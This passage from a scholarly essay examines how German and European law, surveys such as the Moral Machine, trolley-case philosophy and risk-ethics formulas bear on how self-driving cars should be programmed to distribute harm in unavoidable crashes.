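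Hilgendorf, who led the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, also relies on permitted risk. Joerden reads him as treating it as a limit on liability for negligence, and objects that the programmer acts with intent. Hilgendorf suspects that lawyers can maintain that one life weighs as much as infinitely many only while such decisions remain hypothetical textbook cases. Yet von Ungern-Sternberg cites him for the view that a human driver who steers into previously uninvolved people generally has no excuse. The two positions are compatible, since a lawyer can deny the driver an excuse and still doubt that the same rule suits a fleet of cars.

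### Does the aircraft judgment apply to road traffic?

Parliament could end the dispute in criminal law by authorising programs that take the number of victims into account, but only if the constitution allows it. Most German legal scholars think it does not. Relying on the Federal Constitutional Court's aircraft judgment, they read the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1) of the Basic Law as a strict ban on offsetting lives against one another. Schuster reports that most criminal lawyers also treat the judgment as decisive for section 34. The court, however, expressly left the criminal law question open.

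Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, takes a different view and points out that the law already distributes risks of death in advance. Her examples include compulsory vaccination, the criteria for allocating donor organs and the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War. She concludes that a state may, but need not, require cars to minimise deaths, because it has discretion in how it protects life and because cars will hardly ever have to choose between one person and a hundred. She called the commission's findings on this point "rather cryptic", but two years later she cited its equal-risk passage in support of her position.

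Those who would confine the judgment to aircraft argue that a minister who orders the air force to shoot down a plane targets the people in it, whereas a crash program, as von Ungern-Sternberg puts it, only distributes the risks of driving so as to protect as many lives as possible. This distinction has some merit, but it may be weaker than it seems. The court objected that the state would be using the killing of the passengers as a means to save others. Strictly speaking, though, only the plane has to be destroyed to save the people on the ground, who would be just as safe if it were empty. Likewise, the death of a pedestrian on the pavement does not help save the people whom the car avoids. If the passengers are nevertheless mere objects of a rescue operation, the pedestrian might be one too.

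Another argument is that a car compares probabilities of death rather than choosing between certain deaths. In one of von Ungern-Sternberg's examples, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 55% chance of dying if the car swerves. Suppose three people on the road each have a 40% chance (an invented figure) of dying if it does not. Swerving then lowers the expected number of deaths from 1.2 to 0.55, but it exposes one person to a higher risk than any of the three faced. A rule that favours swerving here has to add up the risks of different people, which is very close to what opponents of offsetting reject. In the aircraft case, moreover, uncertainty counted against shooting the plane down.

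Road users also share a risk in a way that airline passengers and spectators in a stadium do not. If they had to choose a rule without knowing their own position, behind what John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, they might well choose the one that saves more people. This is probably the best of the three arguments, but it stretches the criminal lawyers' idea of a community of danger. That idea covered people already threatened by the same accident, and the argument extends it to everyone who uses the roads, including the child on the pavement.

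Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks parliament should decide how far the danger zone extends. It could include anyone within reach of a car that cannot stop, everyone on the carriageway, or only the people in the car's own lane. Parliament could rule, for example, that a car in a dilemma never leaves the road, so that software would confine it much as rails confine a train. She thinks the most convincing reason for such a limit is that it makes accidents predictable.

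The proposal would define "non-involved parties", which rule 9 does not. It would protect the child in Joerden's example while still allowing a car to take the number of victims into account on the carriageway. However, a car would sometimes kill five people on the road when it could have killed one on the pavement, and someone who wants to count victims because every life matters equally may not accept that.

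### The right to life under the European Convention

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, but the Convention has no express guarantee of human dignity like the one in the Basic Law. The European Court of Human Rights holds that states must refrain from killing people and must also protect them from known dangers. One can argue from this that a state must regulate dilemma situations and may favour the larger group.

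The argument starts from the state's duty to take reasonable precautions against the known dangers of traffic. The state cannot leave decisions about life and death to companies that need to please their customers. A Mercedes representative, for example, had announced that the firm's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Every possible policy therefore needs a justification. If the state requires cars to spare the larger group, it is responsible for deaths in the smaller one. If it forbids this, it lets more people die. A random choice would also lead to more deaths over time. If the state makes no rule, manufacturers decide. Article 2 arguably neither requires nor prohibits counting victims, so the state may choose, and its duty to protect life could favour saving the larger group even if the people in the smaller group are almost certain to die.

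The European Court's decision in *Finogenov* gives this some support. In the Moscow theatre siege, Russian forces used a gas that endangered both the hostages and the hostage-takers. The court did not consider its use a violation of the right to life, mainly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. However, the rescuers were trying to save the people they endangered, whereas a car that swerves does not help the pedestrian it hits.

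Defenders of the German view have other replies. Article 2(2) allows lethal force only for purposes such as defending someone against unlawful violence, making an arrest or putting down a riot, and steering a car into a pedestrian serves none of them. A duty to protect life generally leaves the choice of means to the state, as von Ungern-Sternberg stresses, so Germany could fulfil it by requiring cars to brake and stay in their lane. And the Federal Constitutional Court has held that the state may protect life only by constitutional means.

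These replies work well against the claim that a state must favour the larger group, but much less well against the claim that it must make some rule, because a duty to brake and stay in lane would also be a rule, and parliament has not enacted one.

### What parliament adopted

The Act on Autonomous Driving of July 2021 added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e(2) requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

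Parliament adopted rule 7's priority for human life and rule 9's ban on distinguishing between people by personal characteristics. It did not adopt the ban on offsetting victims against one another or create a duty to save the greater number. Both omissions were probably deliberate, since the government had already left the number of victims out of its 2017 plans for the law.

A federal decree of June 2022 added that if a car can protect its occupants only by endangering the lives of other road users or uninvolved third parties, it must not give its occupants priority over those people. Two months later, the European Commission adopted similar rules in Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles.

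| Issue | Code (2017) | German Act (2021) and decree (2022) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | No distinctions | No weighting | No weighting |
| Offsetting victims | Prohibited | No express rule | No express rule |
| Number of victims | Programming to reduce injuries may be defensible | Duty to reduce harm, but no rule on numbers | Duty to minimise risks, but no rule on numbers |
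| Occupants and others | No sacrifice of non-involved parties | Others must not rank below occupants | Others must not rank below occupants |

The decree is broader than the last sentence of rule 9, because it protects other road users as well as third parties, and nobody has to decide who counts as non-involved. It is also weaker, because although it stops a manufacturer from putting occupants first, a car whose brakes have failed could apparently still steer at random into either a wall or a bus shelter. This is close to the view of von Ungern-Sternberg, who rejects any priority for passengers and would leave the choice between one life and another to a random generator.

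The Act does not specify whether the number of potential victims may count, and this omission is harder to interpret. Kriebitz and colleagues base their Kantian reading of the Act on the Constitutional Court's case law and the commission's views. The wording of section 1e gives some support to the opposite reading, because the duty to reduce harm comes first and parliament did not adopt the commission's ban on offsetting victims. But courts have to interpret that duty in line with the Basic Law, which again raises the dispute over the aircraft judgment. The European regulation is equally unclear about whether steering towards the smaller group counts as minimising risk.

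Kriebitz and colleagues also criticise the Act for not defining personal characteristics. They ask whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare a pedestrian who is obeying the law. Under von Ungern-Sternberg's approach, a legislator could allow this, because fault concerns what people do, not who they are. But she doubts it would work well in practice. For example, if a bus driver falls asleep and drifts into oncoming traffic, a car that steers at the bus also endangers the innocent passengers on board the bus.

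She argues that software must not use age or sex to rank people. More surprisingly, she would let it use them to predict injuries, since older people and women are more likely to die in a comparable crash. She acknowledges that such a system would often decide against men and younger people. A manufacturer would take a considerable risk by assuming that such a system complies with section 1e.

One can see the Act's silence on numbers as a serious defect, because it leaves manufacturers to decide a question the legislator avoided. It also makes the Act a poor model for countries whose constitutions have no equivalent of Article 1(1). Kriebitz and colleagues also want the public sector to settle the matter, but they do not think a solution is urgent yet. They regard the Act as a proof of concept for vehicles that operate in designated areas under remote human supervision, where dilemmas are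 unlikely.

That is reasonable for a few shuttle buses, but less so for large fleets. Section 1e contains no express justification for a program that steers towards the smaller group. The legal position of a programmer who writes one today still depends on whether a court would agree with Schuster or Joerden.

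## Dilemma experiments and the objections to trolley cases

Parliament left open whether a car may take the number of victims into account, which raises the question of what road users would want. In most studies, respondents would save the larger group, which the commission permits only tentatively. Many would also save the young before the old, which the commission forbids.

### Age, sex and status

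The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors drawings of a self-driving car about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes. It collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories, according to *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review article on Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book about such dilemmas. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports that the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Respondents also favoured people who obeyed the law, people of high status, the physically fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers.

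Several of these preferences conflict with rule 9, which bans distinctions based on personal features. The preference for pedestrians over passengers is closer to the rule's last sentence, which prohibits those involved in creating mobility risks from sacrificing non-involved parties. The preference for saving the larger group fits the rule's provision that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable.

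Visitors to the Moral Machine website could not ask the car to treat both sides equally. Bigman and Gray added that option in a study with fewer than 1,000 participants. The share who would save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat all ages equally. Much of the apparent conflict with rule 9 may therefore come from the survey's design.

Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants still wanted to save as many lives as possible, while 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary material and thinks the two figures are reversed. If he is right, public support for counting victims also depends heavily on forcing people to choose. Even then, the answers would be hard to interpret, because someone could think that saving five people rather than one treats all six equally.

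Sütfeld and colleagues tested whether the way researchers present a dilemma changes the answers. In their first study, 85 people, mostly from the local university, chose which of two obstacles to spare. About half wore a virtual-reality headset and had roughly four seconds to decide, while the rest sat at a screen with no time limit. Everyone made 20 choices in a realistic scene and 20 in a text version. In a second study, 93 people wore the headset throughout and had as little as 1.2 seconds for some choices.

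Across the conditions, participants spared children in about 90% of cases, the elderly in about 10% and female characters in about 60%. Results varied little with the method, except that participants valued old people more in the realistic scenes of the second study and that extreme time pressure weakened the effect of age. This consistency does not show that the answers are right, and most participants were undergraduates, but the preferences by age and gender clearly conflict with rule 9. The experiments did not test how the number of people at risk affected choices, because each choice was between two single obstacles.

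### Passengers, pedestrians and experts

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, varied the number of passengers or pedestrians at risk. They told participants to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and showed them a car that could hit either a boulder, killing everyone inside, or the people on the road ahead. In two experiments, with 325 and 365 participants, the car carried one passenger and there were one, two, five or ten pedestrians. In two more, with 312 and 388 participants, there was one pedestrian and the car carried the same numbers of passengers.

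When the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, most participants chose to sacrifice the passenger, though in one experiment those in the passenger's role did not. As the number of passengers rose, participants became more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian. They favoured their own side throughout, but most of those in the pedestrian's role would still have sacrificed themselves to save several passengers.

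Such answers might merely be polite, so the researchers ran a fifth experiment with 1,380 people, all in the role of a pedestrian facing a car with five passengers. Of those asked directly, 41.0% said that the car should sacrifice the five. The others saw this statement together with one about their month of birth, and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither.

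If a share *π* would sacrifice the passengers and 15.8% of people were born in November or December, the share answering "both or neither" is 0.158*π* + 0.842(1 − *π*). The researchers could solve this for *π* without learning any individual's opinion. They estimated *π* at 40.1%, almost the same as before, so embarrassment does not seem to explain the willingness to die.

Mayer and colleagues contrast this with the commission's ban on sacrificing non-involved parties, which they take to include pedestrians. But the pedestrians in their drawings stood on the road, so if the ban protects only people away from the traffic, such as those on the pavement, the participants did not contradict it. Consent is also a problem, because about 40% of those in the pedestrian's role were unwilling to die for the five, and the other 60% cannot consent on their behalf. The commission likewise holds that nobody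 has a duty to die for others.

Experts disagree at least as much as the public. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who work on automated vehicles or related technology, 33 of them with direct development experience, and presented them with two dilemmas. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, such as the number of people, to see whether the experts would change their minds.

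Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake, but some would kill someone only if the difference was large, and others had practical reasons, such as the difficulty of predicting how a group will move. One rejected counting lives and compared it to taking a healthy person's organs to save ten patients. Ten stressed the rules of the road, and ten stressed responsibility or risk. Five would consider whether the victims were good people, which is hard to reconcile with rule 9. The answers show the range of reasons, but the sample was too selective to show how common each one is among experts.

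Milford and colleagues think that the experts who counted lives directly oppose the code. They rely on the misleading mention of utilitarian considerations in the English version of rule 2, not on the permission in rule 9. The experts are therefore closer to the code than the researchers suggest, at least when everyone at risk is on the road. Eight experts also refused to send the car onto the pavement, however many occupants it carried, because the occupants had accepted the risk of travelling. Their position is very close to the last sentence of rule 9.

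### What a preference can show

Surveys of how people judge do not establish that they judge correctly. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, adds that few respondents have experience of such cars and that researchers usually do not ask them for reasons. Respondents' attitudes can also be inconsistent. In one well-known study, people wanted other people's cars to minimise harm but preferred that their own car protect them, and no general rule could satisfy both wishes. Buying preferences also do not predict public approval. The Mercedes announcement about putting occupants first caused an outcry in 2016, and the firm's representative retracted it.

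Preferences still matter in practice, because people may refuse to use or share the road with cars whose rules they find abhorrent. They could also bear on the commission's argument that a general program is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be hit. To test this, researchers would have to ask people who do not know which position they will occupy. Mayer and colleagues assigned roles instead, although they mention another study in which people who first reasoned without knowing their position were later more willing to save the greater number.

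Paulo and Kirchmair propose a more cautious use of surveys. They would compare public preferences with established moral theories and use human rights to break ties. On age, they find both the public and the theories divided, so they apply the right to equality and reach the same ban as rule 9. Hölzer objects that human rights may rule out some policies without settling which of the remaining ones to adopt. For example, German lawyers disagree about what human dignity requires regarding the number of victims.

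### What Foot and Thomson wanted to explain

Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosophers who made trolley cases famous, used them to try to explain why people judge apparently similar killings differently, not to regulate traffic. Foot compared a judge who could prevent riots by executing an innocent person with the driver of a runaway tram who could steer away from five people and towards one. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one but the judge must not order the execution. German criminal lawyers had used such cases before Foot and Thomson to discuss guilt.

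One explanation is that the judge intends the death as a means, whereas the driver only foresees it. Foot preferred the explanation that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. The judge would break the stricter duty in order to help. The driver will harm someone either way, so may choose the lesser harm.

Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can operate a switch. On Foot's account, the bystander should do nothing, because he would be killing one person to help five. Thomson nevertheless thought it permissible to turn the trolley, but not to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In one study that Paulo and Kirchmair cite, about 90% of respondents accepted turning the trolley and about 10% accepted pushing the man. Philosophers have never agreed on what explains the difference, and in 2008 Thomson gave up the view that the bystander may turn the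 trolley.

These distinctions help clarify the legal dispute. Schuster treats the programmer like Foot's driver, who faces two duties not to kill, while Joerden's programmer is more like the bystander, who can refrain from killing and let others die. But the thought experiments cannot establish which description fits someone who writes software years before a crash. Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) notes that the trolley problem influenced the commission's report. If so, the commission was right to be suspicious of the comparison.

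### Real crashes and ordinary traffic

Nyholm and Jilles Smids make three objections to relying on trolley cases. The cases leave out most of what matters in a real decision, set aside who is responsible for the danger, and assume that the results of each choice are certain. Programmers cannot ignore any of these things. A car can also take many paths between the two that a trolley case offers.

Another difficulty, according to Hölzer, is that current systems cannot reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are present. If so, the ban on distinguishing between people hardly constrains manufacturers, and a program designed to reduce the number of victims may lack the count it needs. Even if nobody programs a car to prefer adults, it might hit children more often because they are small and harder to detect.

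Hölzer concludes that a car should brake by default, at least until it can predict much more accurately what swerving would do. He cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which allows swerving only if it is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision with another road user and does not force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. A simple default would be convenient for a manufacturer, but his argument from uncertainty is still a good one.

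However, braking does not remove the need for a principle. Nyholm notes that braking may not be realistic on slippery roads or when heavy traffic is approaching from behind. He compares the belief that cars need no crash programming to the belief that the *Titanic* needed no lifeboats. A rule of always braking also leaves the remaining danger with the people in the car's lane.

Rarity does not make dilemmas unimportant. Milford and colleagues argue that life-and-death cases are bound to occur when millions of cars drive billions of miles. Hypothetically, if ten million cars each drove 10,000 kilometres a year, they would cover 100 billion kilometres in total, and a dilemma that arose once every billion kilometres would occur a hundred times a year. Cars with the same software would apply the same rule each time.

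Trolley cases also distract from ordinary driving, where cars make ethical trade-offs much more often. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Its passenger is in a hurry, the opposite lane is empty, and a double yellow line forbids crossing. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the traffic rules.

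In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), Krügel and Uhl argue that cars distribute risks between road users in regular traffic whether or not anyone intends it. Participants in their representative German survey cared about more than avoiding collisions and were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others. This suggests that the conflict between passengers and pedestrians may be milder when people compare risks than when they must choose who dies.

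### The ethics of risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, propose a way to calculate and distribute these risks. Three of the five authors are engineers, and one is Lütge, the commission member. For each path the car could take, it estimates the probability *p* that a given person will be in a collision and the harm *H* that the person would suffer. The risk to that person is

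*R* = *p* × *H*.

The probability reflects sensor errors, hidden areas and uncertainty about what others will do. The car estimates harm on a single scale from physical facts such as mass, speed and angle of impact, and from whether the person is on foot or in a vehicle. It does not use age or put a price on lives.

Comparing the risks to different people is harder. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist while a lorry is driving alongside in the next lane. The car can pass close to the lorry, pass midway between the lorry and the cyclist, or brake and stay behind the cyclist, where another vehicle may run into it. The figures are invented, and the maximum harm is 1.

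| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Difference | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lorry | 0.2% × 1 = 0.002 | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 1 |
| Midway | 0.8% × 1 = 0.008 | 1.6% × 0.5 = 0.008 | 0.016 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay behind | 1% × 0.2 = 0.002 | 8% × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.2 |

Under the Bayesian principle, the car minimises the total risk and passes close to the lorry. Under the equality principle, it minimises the differences between people's risks and drives midway. Under the maximin principle, it minimises the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and stays behind.

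Geisslinger and colleagues reject using any of the principles alone. The first ignores fairness. The second would have a car kill two people for certain rather than expose one of them to a tiny risk of a slight injury. The third would have it inflict a harm of 0.99 with certainty on any number of people to avoid a 1% chance of a harm of 1 to one person. They therefore have the car take the path with the lowest weighted sum of the three quantities.

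Much of the ethical decision now lies in choosing the weights. If total risk and difference each have a weight of 1 in the example, the car drives midway when the weight on the worst harm is below 0.02 and stays behind when that weight is higher. An engineer can calculate this threshold but cannot derive the right weight from crash data. The method still improves on the trolley case because it makes the trade-off explicit and applies to ordinary driving as well as to crashes.

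### Does rule 9 forbid such calculations?

Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Risk Management Core*, a safety engineering paper first posted in 2023, that the code prohibits risk assessments based on dilemma situations, and they give Geisslinger's proposal as an example. They quote the code's bans on distinguishing by personal features and on offsetting victims in support.

The objection is incomplete because it leaves out the next sentence of rule 9, which permits general programming. Geisslinger and colleagues rely on the commission's explanation of that permission. Their method is also meant for all driving, so it does not start from dilemmas.

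Salem and colleagues accept some uses of risk calculations. They use the positive balance of risks in rule 2 as a safety test for an imaginary fleet of 1,000 vans in Berlin. On their assumptions, the vans would fail because they would kill one pedestrian a year at crossings, a much higher rate per hour than that of human drivers. But a fleet could pass this test while moving risk from its passengers to pedestrians, so the test cannot replace a rule for distributing risk.

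The objection is stronger for a pure dilemma, such as an empty car that is certain to kill either five people or one. In both cases the worst harm is 1, and the lone person's risk differs by 1 from that of each of the five. Only the total risk differs, so if it has any positive weight, the car kills the one. Geisslinger's formula therefore gives the utilitarian answer in the classic trolley case, and whether rule 9 allows that answer depends on the unresolved meaning of offsetting.

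Even outside such cases, the permission does not cover every choice of weights, because a lower total can still mean a higher risk for some people, which would fail the equal-risk condition. A regulator could reject any weights that left cyclists, pedestrians or passengers worse off.

The formula also does not specially protect non-involved parties. In Geisslinger and colleagues' illustration, the possible paths stay on the road, which would protect people on the pavement. If a manufacturer let the car consider paths beyond the kerb, the same calculation could send it into a bystander whenever that lowered the sum, and the last sentence of rule 9 would then require a separate prohibition.
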